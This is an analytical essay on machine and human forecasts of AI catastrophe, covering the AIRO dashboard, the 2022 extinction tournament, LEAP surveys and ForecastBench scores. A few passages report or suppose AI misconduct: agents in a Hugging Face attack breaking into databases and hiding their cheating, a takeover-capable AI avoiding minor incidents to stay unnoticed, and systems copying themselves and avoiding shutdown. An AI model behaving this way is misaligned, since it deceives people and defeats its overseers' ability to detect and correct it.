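The figures for other causes are harder to explain. They imply a risk of 0.03% in the first year and an average of 0.18% a year from then until the end of 2030, a sixfold jump, before the rate falls to about 0.09%. Nothing obvious about nuclear weapons, natural pandemics or asteroids would make 2028 six times as dangerous as 2027. The forecasts may assume that AI will make wars and epidemics more likely without being their proximate cause. The jump could also be an accident of subtracting one median from another, since the medians for different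 questions may come from different models. Or the models may tend to answer "almost zero" to any question about the next year and "about 1%" to any question about the next few years, an error that readers could look for in the individual models' forecasts.

In a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026, the economist Tim Harford reported AIRO's forecasts as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050 for a catastrophe caused by AI, and 8.5% by 2050 for one from any cause. These figures match the launch forecasts except for AI by 2050, which was 6% at launch. Harford doesn't mention a change, and he may have read a different line of the dashboard. If the forecast did move, the risk from AI fell by more than one percentage point while the total stayed at 8.5%, so the risk from everything else must have risen from 2.5% to more than 3.5%. It is hard to think of a fortnight's news that would cause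 both changes. Random variation in the models' answers would be a simpler explanation.

### Faster and slower AI progress

AIRO's conditional forecasts link the risk to the pace of AI development. Each model predicts the highest ECI score that any AI will have reached six months later, then forecasts the risks if progress is faster or slower than predicted. On 10 September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one in four chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the panel. That would raise the median forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

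The factor for faster progress limits the factor for slower progress, because a model's unconditional forecast should be the average of its forecasts for all the ways progress might go. The 75th percentile is the midpoint of the faster half of outcomes, so it roughly represents that half. If the faster half has a factor of 1.42, the slower half needs a factor of about 0.58 for the two to average 1, which would put the risk at 0.27%. A much higher forecast for slow progress would be inconsistent with the model's other forecasts.

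A 42% increase is large for a condition that covers only six months. The models seem to treat a high score in March 2027 as a sign of rapid progress for years afterwards, which is reasonable. But slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the same proportion, because a high score may also be a sign of weak regulation or intense competition, which could raise the risk in other ways. Astral Codex Ten calls this a known flaw in conditional forecasting. It adds that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute describes its forecasts for different policies as preliminary.

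### Cost, coverage and frequency

The institute makes fairly modest claims for AIRO. It calls automated forecasting a "promising supplement to human elicitation", and says the models' record on its benchmark of short-run questions gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It also warns readers not to mistake the forecasts of smaller harms for forecasts of deaths alone. Its main argument for automation is that the models can answer many questions, and answer them often.

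Low cost makes a weekly dashboard possible. According to Astral Codex Ten, putting a team of superforecasters on a problem would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Suppose that each of the four AIRO models answered 100 questions a week at $8 per answer, the price of FutureSearch's forecast about colds. The 20,800 answers in a year would cost about $166,000. The low price is not evidence of accuracy, but it would let the institute repeat each forecast several times on the same day to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has happened.

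Broad coverage is a clearer benefit, because a person asked for 80 probabilities, covering every combination of risk, threshold and deadline, would probably get careless, while a model doesn't tire. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe company who forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machines would supply it. A single p(doom) similarly leaves out the kind of catastrophe, though a government would prepare differently for an engineered virus than for a loss of control. AIRO helps by forecasting biological, cyber and misalignment risks separately. But a model's 80 answers come from one set of assumptions, so a mistake about the pace of AI progress could distort all of them. The odd jump in the risk from other causes also suggests that a model's answers can be inconsistent even though it doesn't tire.

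People can already forecast weekly, at least on a smaller scale. Sentinel, a group that includes forecasters from the well-known Samotsvety team, monitors events that could lead to large catastrophes and updates its forecasts as they develop. In one late-2025 bulletin, Sentinel put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52%, down from 61% a week earlier, with individual forecasts ranging from 36% to 65%. Frequent updates are useful for a question like this, where the deadline was weeks away and each day's news mattered, but less so for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, which should seldom change much in a week.

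### Risk, news and noise

AIRO's numbers can change because the models found new evidence about the danger, responded to publicity that contained no new evidence, or gave different answers by chance. They can also change because the panel itself changed.

Chance alone could move AIRO's weekly median considerably. In Kauk's survey, a model's single answers typically varied by about 4 points around an average near 10%. If AIRO's models vary proportionally as much, and each answers once a week, their median will typically be a fifth to a quarter above or below its long-run level. For a long-run level of 6%, that is more than a percentage point, enough to account for Harford's lower figure. This estimate is rough because Kauk's models could not search the web, while AIRO's can. Searching may make the answers vary less if the models find the same facts, or more if they find different articles.

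Changes in the panel could matter even more. If a new model that answered 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75% without any change in the world. Models will probably be replaced often. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by November 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. If both are eligible, AIRO's rule would add them to the panel. Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, so they price the old and new baskets over the same period. AIRO could run the outgoing and incoming models side by side for a few weeks and report the difference.

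Even people find it difficult to separate news from evidence. Harford was puzzled that one Anthropic researcher's post about extinction attracted so much attention, since insiders had made similar warnings for years. Harvard Gazette reports that the company's prospectus for investors also warned of an "existential threat to humanity", but a company has reason to list every conceivable danger in a legal document. In November, many forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought that many of the forecasters "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". On that view, the timing of the jump in their forecasts reflected when the report came out rather than when the risk changed.

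Forecasts with the shortest deadlines should change most in response to such news. AIRO's September forecast of 0.01% for the next twelve months gives almost no weight to the possibility that alarming views are right. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. If his view implied a 10% chance of a catastrophe on AIRO's scale within the year, a forecaster who gave that view only a 1% chance of being correct would have to add 0.1 percentage points to the forecast, making it eleven times as high.

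The dashboard's past figures will make it possible to test the forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe. Good forecasts should change only when something unexpected happens, so last week's change should not help predict this week's. If the series is only noise around a steady level, an unusually high week will tend to precede a lower one, and successive changes will have a correlation of about −0.5. If the forecasts adjust to news too slowly, the correlation will be positive. With a year of weekly figures, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.28 in either direction, so pure noise should be easy to detect. If the forecasts react to publicity, they would rise after the headlines and then decline predictably over the next month or so. The panel would have to stay the same throughout, or the analysis would have to correct for each replacement.

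A series could pass this test and still be ten times too high, because the test examines only the changes. The institute could also give the same models the week's news with and without an alarming article that repeats old information. If the forecasts were higher with the article, publicity would be part of the reason.

### From small harms to large ones

Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's range of thresholds because people can observe smaller losses, which he thinks "might well tell us something about larger risks". Smaller losses might indicate how common larger ones are, or which forecasters to trust.

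Insurers and earthquake scientists often use the first approach. They record many small events and fit a curve that describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. One common curve is a power law. If *P*(*x*) is the yearly chance of an event that kills at least *x* people, then

*P*(*x*) = *P*(*x*₀) × (*x*₀/*x*)^*α*,

where *x*₀ is a size for which the risk is known and *α* controls how fast the risk falls. Take the 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, the experts' median in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*. An epidemic that killed 800 million people would be 8,000 times as large.

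| *α* | Risk falls by a factor of | Yearly risk of 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 89 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 0.00004% |

The answer depends heavily on *α*, but a good record of smaller events would narrow the range of plausible values. With 100 recorded events and a true value of 0.5, the usual estimate of *α* would be within about 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time, and the forecast for 800 million deaths would be within a factor of about 2.4. Few catastrophe forecasts are nearly that precise. But the calculation assumes that one curve fits everything from a local outbreak to a worldwide disaster.

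That assumption is more believable for some dangers than for others. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, for example, the agents broke into outside databases and hid their cheating. Ordinary criminals do this too, and the losses from such break-ins may well help predict the losses from worse ones. Casper expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded model or one whose weights anyone can download, and smaller attacks could involve the same kinds of model.

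Loss of control is different because an AI system capable of taking over, and inclined to, would have good reason to avoid minor incidents that gave it away. A record with few incidents might therefore not mean the risk is low. Small disasters also change what people do. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion could lead to rules that prevented one costing $200 billion. In that case, more small harms would mean less risk of a large one, and a curve fitted to past events would show the risk rising when it was falling.

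AIRO's smaller thresholds measure cumulative harm, so a thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $220 million in damage would reach $220 billion. That total would be little evidence of whether one event could kill a tenth of humanity.

Without a curve, small harms set only a high upper limit on the risk of large ones. Ten years without any AI-caused event of 100,000 deaths would rule out only a yearly risk above 26%, at 95% confidence. Every forecast on the dashboard is far below that.

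Testing the forecasters on smaller harms seems more promising. Questions about losses of a few billion dollars may resolve within a year or two, and the probabilities are high enough to score usefully. If such events have a 10% chance, it takes about 82 independent questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a forecaster who says 10% over one who says 20%. Distinguishing a correct forecast of 0.1% from a forecast of 1% to the same standard takes about 445. Repeating the forecasts weekly doesn't speed this up much, because 52 forecasts of the same event share one outcome. A model that did well on these questions would deserve more trust about cybercrime and epidemics, but it might still be badly wrong about catastrophes, which depend on steps that don't occur in smaller events.

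Insurance offers another way to assess losses that have never happened. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A detailed scenario can show how much a disaster would cost and who would pay, but not how likely it is, so the exercise would complement AIRO's probabilities.

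### AIRO and the other machine-made estimates

AIRO's forecasts, Noah Predict's 0.85% and Kauk's 10% can look contradictory, but they answer different questions.

| | Event | Deadline | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | End of 2050; end of 2100 | Median of four models that search the web | 6%; 12.3% |
| Noah Predict | AI wipes out humanity | Ten years | Commercial system that tracks public data | 0.85% |
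| Kauk | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 241 models answering from memory | 10% |

The deadlines are the easiest difference to adjust for. AIRO has no published figure for September 2036, when Noah Predict's ten years end, but its yearly rates imply a risk of about 2.1% by then. Noah Predict's estimate is lower, as it should be, because it counts only events that kill everyone. Together, the two figures imply that about 40% of AI catastrophes in the next decade would end in extinction. By 2100, Noah Predict's rate implies a risk of about 6.1%, half of AIRO's 12.3%. These shares are high, given that a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion survivors. They are possible if the most likely AI catastrophe is a takeover that leaves nobody alive. If it is an engineered virus, then probably either Noah Predict's figure is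 too high or AIRO's is too low.

Comparing AIRO with Kauk's survey takes more guesswork. Kauk's question includes events after 2100 and disempowerment without mass death, which AIRO covers in a separate forecast. It leaves out catastrophes from which humanity recovers. If half of AIRO's 12.3% comes from catastrophes that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, those account for about 6 of Kauk's 10 percentage points. The other 4 would have to come from disempowerment without mass death and events after 2100. If the share were 20%, about 7.5 points would have to come from those two sources. Either amount is plausible, and the two estimates contradict each other only if the share is above about 80%.

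So many combinations fit that the agreement is weak evidence for any of the numbers. AIRO's models share much of their training text with Kauk's models. They can also search the web, where they may find the institute's expert surveys, Kauk's paper or the dashboard's own earlier forecasts. Unless the harness blocks such pages, the forecast could be holding steady at 6% partly because the models read that figure online.

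## The human forecasts that AI numbers are compared with

AIRO's models estimate a 19% chance that some catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Human forecasters answered almost the same question four years earlier in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The models' estimate looks about right compared with the experts' and about twice too high compared with the superforecasters', but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

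### The tournament of 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The rest were experts, some on particular threats such as AI or nuclear weapons and others on existential risk in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written rationales that improved other people's forecasts. The institute also tried out bonuses for participants who both argued persuasively and predicted well what others would forecast, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

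The two groups disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. Relative to their catastrophe figures, this is roughly as if experts expected 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and superforecasters expected 11%. Noah Predict's and AIRO's estimates for AI imply a ratio of about 40%.

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, according to figures that readers quoted below the announcement. They therefore considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that engineered pandemics were about 30 times as likely as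 nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His question was somewhat broader, but that hardly explains a reversal of this size.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers are quite different, so the tournament probably measured, in part, participants' general sense of how fragile the world is.

The two groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. During the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The "expert median" thus comes from people who had agreed to spend months debating catastrophe and extinction, and specialists who declined the invitation may well have had different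 views.

The format of the answers may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds (one in so many) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, because most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold reduction would lower the superforecasters' median for extinction from 1% to 0.1%.

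### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts grew out of reciprocal scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed it for questions whose answers arrive too late to be useful, or never. The organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. The organiser can score the teams within days, even on a forecast about 2050.

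The hope is that forecasters will score best by making an honest effort. Suppose one team has studied engineered pandemics and puts the risk by 2050 at 2%. If its members expect the other team to study the same evidence just as carefully, 2% is also their best guess at the other team's median.

But other answers can be just as stable. Suppose both teams know of a famous estimate of 10%. If each team expects the other to say 10%, both do best by saying 10%, even if nobody believes it. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a beauty contest in which people win by picking the faces that others will pick. Karger and colleagues recognise the problem and want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Separating the teams prevents them from agreeing on an answer, but they can still converge on a number they all know.

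Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters for using information that the other team lacks. A virologist who has seen an unpublished result that doubles the risk can expect a better score if she ignores it, because the other team hasn't seen it. The method also doesn't penalize errors that both teams share, so two teams whose estimates are both ten times too high can earn perfect scores.

For these reasons Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard". They would trust a measure only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict things that researchers can check. They also recommend "shadowing", or asking people for both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's. On short-run questions, people who do well on one measure tend to do well on the other, but whether this holds over decades is unknown.

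In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may mean that better judges were less worried, but the pattern could arise even if the worried minority were right about the risk. People often assume that others think as they do, which leads to larger errors for those with high forecasts. If most forecasts are near 1% and a few are above 20%, someone at 25% who assumes that others agree will be much further off than someone at 0.5% who does the same.

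The institute used the same kind of question when it launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts repeatedly. The question asked panellists which answer the panel would later choose, but the institute at first reported the replies as ordinary probabilities. A panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose an answer may not give that answer a 30% chance of being true. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

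### Why months of argument changed few minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a design meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill, with prizes to push both groups towards a shared and better estimate. They did not reach one, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence impartially. They think it fits people who look for confirmation of their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when the outcome is too distant for a mistake to embarrass them. They note that strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The overestimates are real errors, but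 the extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in 2045 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Several participants blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, one remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback from about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

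The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up in which 22 people with opposed views worked together on their disagreement. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. (Karger gave 25% and 0.1% in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris.) Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, largely understood one another's arguments by the end. They still hardly converged, which makes it hard to blame most of the disagreement on lack of time or misunderstanding.

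Disagreement about the near future didn't explain the gap either. The institute asked both groups how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the best of these questions would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, to be consistent they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09%. Each side could therefore see what it expected by 2030 and have almost no reason to change its estimate.

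The sceptics and the worried group both thought AI systems would probably outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, not far above the sceptics' 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and forecasts for 2100 make the two sides seem to disagree more about the eventual danger than they do.

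### How the tournament's short-run questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to the outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

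| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four questions were independent, the logarithmic score would favour the experts by about 4.2 nats, or odds of 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because one unexpected acceleration in language models would produce all four surprises. The result is decent evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would develop, but much weaker evidence about their judgement in general.

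Outside AI, expecting rapid change made the experts' forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

The groups of tournament participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

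Two crude formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, though not the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both formulas give zero for human extinction, so their success doesn't help in choosing between estimates of 1% and 6%.

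The most important result for long-run forecasts is that participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The institute found no significant relationship for any of the risks.

This may partly reflect the limits of the short-run questions. Participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage a reader quoted below the tournament's announcement, so we can't tell from their scores on those questions which camp to believe about 2100. The next batch of questions, which resolve in 2030, may separate the camps better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

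### What the expert panel forecast in 2026

At AIRO's launch, the institute compared its figures with human forecasts from LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The AIRO announcement gives one expert forecast for each deadline, while the institute's summary of the survey gives the forecasts by scenario. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

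| AI catastrophe killing over 10% | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, as cited for AIRO | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| AIRO's models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The cited figures fit the scenarios well. If the rapid scenario gets about a quarter of the weight and the slow one gets the rest, the weighted average is 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050. This check is rough because AI progress could fall between the two scenarios.

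AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are higher than even the experts' forecasts for rapid progress, but its forecast for 2030 is less than half of theirs. If the only difference were that the models assigned a higher probability to rapid progress, their forecasts should be close to the experts' rapid-progress forecasts for every year. The models seem to place the danger later than the experts do, or to assign a higher risk to advanced AI once it has arrived.

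In this survey, the old division between experts and superforecasters was much less visible on questions about nearer events. Experts put the chance of the AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster put it at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030.

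Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. The panel could have correctly predicted government intervention and still received no credit.

One of the panel's forecasts should be checkable soon. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. For 2026, the experts expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. An accurate forecast would suggest that the panel understands cybercrime, but the tournament gives little reason to think that this accuracy would help much in judging who is right about 2100.

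### Forecasts over 25 years

At least one study has directly tested whether people can forecast over decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered changes in national borders and in which countries had nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted as a nuclear power only if it declared that it had the weapons and had carried out at least one verifiable test explosion.

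Tetlock and colleagues chose national borders and nuclear arsenals as subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Both change rarely, and for reasons that people have studied. Forecasting them is harder than seeing that Pakistan was more likely to build a bomb than Iceland, but easier than naming the US president 25 years ahead, which nobody could do. The researchers used only variables that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, which left enough events to score.

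The results justify some confidence in long-range expert forecasts, but not much. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had shown no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. These results suggest that some expert knowledge remains useful over long periods, and that shorter-range performance can indicate on which subjects it will. They are consistent with the tournament's zero correlation, because Tetlock and colleagues compared accuracy on the same subject over different time ranges, whereas the tournament compared accuracy on one set of subjects with opinions about another.

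Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers had expected something like this because specialists thought nuclear war less likely than other people did. The specialists' good record therefore depends partly on there having been no nuclear war, and they may have judged that risk well or been lucky. Forecasts of extinction have the same problem in an extreme form, because people can score them only if humanity survives.

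The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The 25-year questions were a minor part of a larger project, and few people had expected forecasters to show any skill that far ahead. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. An "expert" was anyone with postgraduate training in a relevant discipline who saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Even without these flaws, the study would have tested forecasts of events with a base rate of at least 5%, which are very different from events that have never happened.

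In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. He had looked for lessons in them on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and had commissioned a new study of them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were clear but hard to check. For example, one from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but sources define cities differently and don't always have figures for the right year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been overconfident or perfectly calibrated. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare the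 forecasts with, and often no plan to check the results.

Tetlock's earlier projects avoided most of these faults but mainly covered shorter periods. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, were for events one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser also examined the common claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance after five years. He found that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed.

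The Persuasion Tournament and AIRO correct several of the faults on Muehlhauser's list. Their questions have explicit thresholds and deadlines, the answers are probabilities, and the tournament's organisers compared people's forecasts with those of simple formulas. Incentives for the long-run questions remain weak, since nobody who estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 will lose money or much reputation by being wrong. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that such forecasts are more like opinion polls. That description is fair for extinction but too dismissive of the 25-year results on nuclear weapons.

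### Judging a model by its distance from people

Researchers can score an AI forecaster immediately by measuring how close its forecasts come to a human median. This amounts to reciprocal scoring with a model as one of the teams, but a model trained on the tournament's results can easily cheat by matching them from memory. To prevent this, researchers could collect human forecasts on new questions and keep them private until the models had answered. A close match under those conditions would show that the model reasons much as people do.

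A model trained to match human forecasts would also learn people's mistakes. Suppose that in 2022 a model had given AI a 40% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It would have scored badly if judged by its distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, and a developer who trained models to reduce that distance would have trained them away from the better forecast. People can discover such a mistake when a question resolves after a few years, but the model would go on repeating a mistake about extinction by 2100.

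Human medians are more useful for finding out why a model disagrees with people. The institute could give AIRO's models LEAP's two scenarios, word for word. If the models answered 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, as the experts did, they would disagree with the experts only about how fast AI is advancing, and the next few years would provide evidence on that. If they answered 4% even for slow progress, the disagreement would be about how dangerous AI is, and it would probably be as hard to settle as the one between the experts and the superforecasters.

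## Short-run accuracy on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Almost none of this evidence covers forecasts more than a year ahead. AI forecasters have also done worst on questions about AI progress, the subject that matters most for AIRO's forecasts.

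### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test made up entirely of questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are due, so no model can have read the outcome in training. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A program generates the other half from templates and public data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One of these might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

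Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, with deadlines of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years. This is a good design for measuring how accuracy falls with time, because only the question's deadline changes.

Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those who got easier ones. To correct for this, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market gave 60% to an event that happened and a forecaster gave it 70%, the market's squared error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.09, so the forecaster is 0.07 better than the market. For a forecaster who submitted the market's price,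 the difference would be zero.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines as 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average adjusted Brier score. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50 if the questions are of average difficulty.

The human comparison group consists of 39 superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024. Over nine days, each answered 20 questions from a set of 200, and about halfway through they could read one another's reasoning and discuss it. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the institute scored the median. The superforecasters were the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096. The best model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast of 500 members of the public, which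 scored 0.121.

### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

In early 2026 the superforecasters scored 70.6 on the Brier Index and the two best AI systems scored 67.9, according to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including some from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several language models and uses another to analyse their reasoning.

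The phrase means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, luck in the choice of questions would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system the figure was 14%, which is weaker support for parity than the phrase suggests. By the usual approximation, a true gap twice as large as the observed one fits Google DeepMind's result just as well as no gap. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

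On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous recalculation from the published data, puts the August scores at 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. Their score is based on only 57 resolved questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 Brier points (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). These intervals mostly overlap, so the one-point lead is very weak evidence that Cassi's system is the better forecaster.

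Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The systems and the superforecasters answered different questions in different years, so their scores can be compared only through the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and in July it was planning a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked largely alone is less convincing, because the second half of the exercise allowed discussion.

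Its other criticism is about copying market prices. Systems on the main leaderboard are given the market price of each question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price in their prompt. None did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The institute also runs its own simpler models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating the price.

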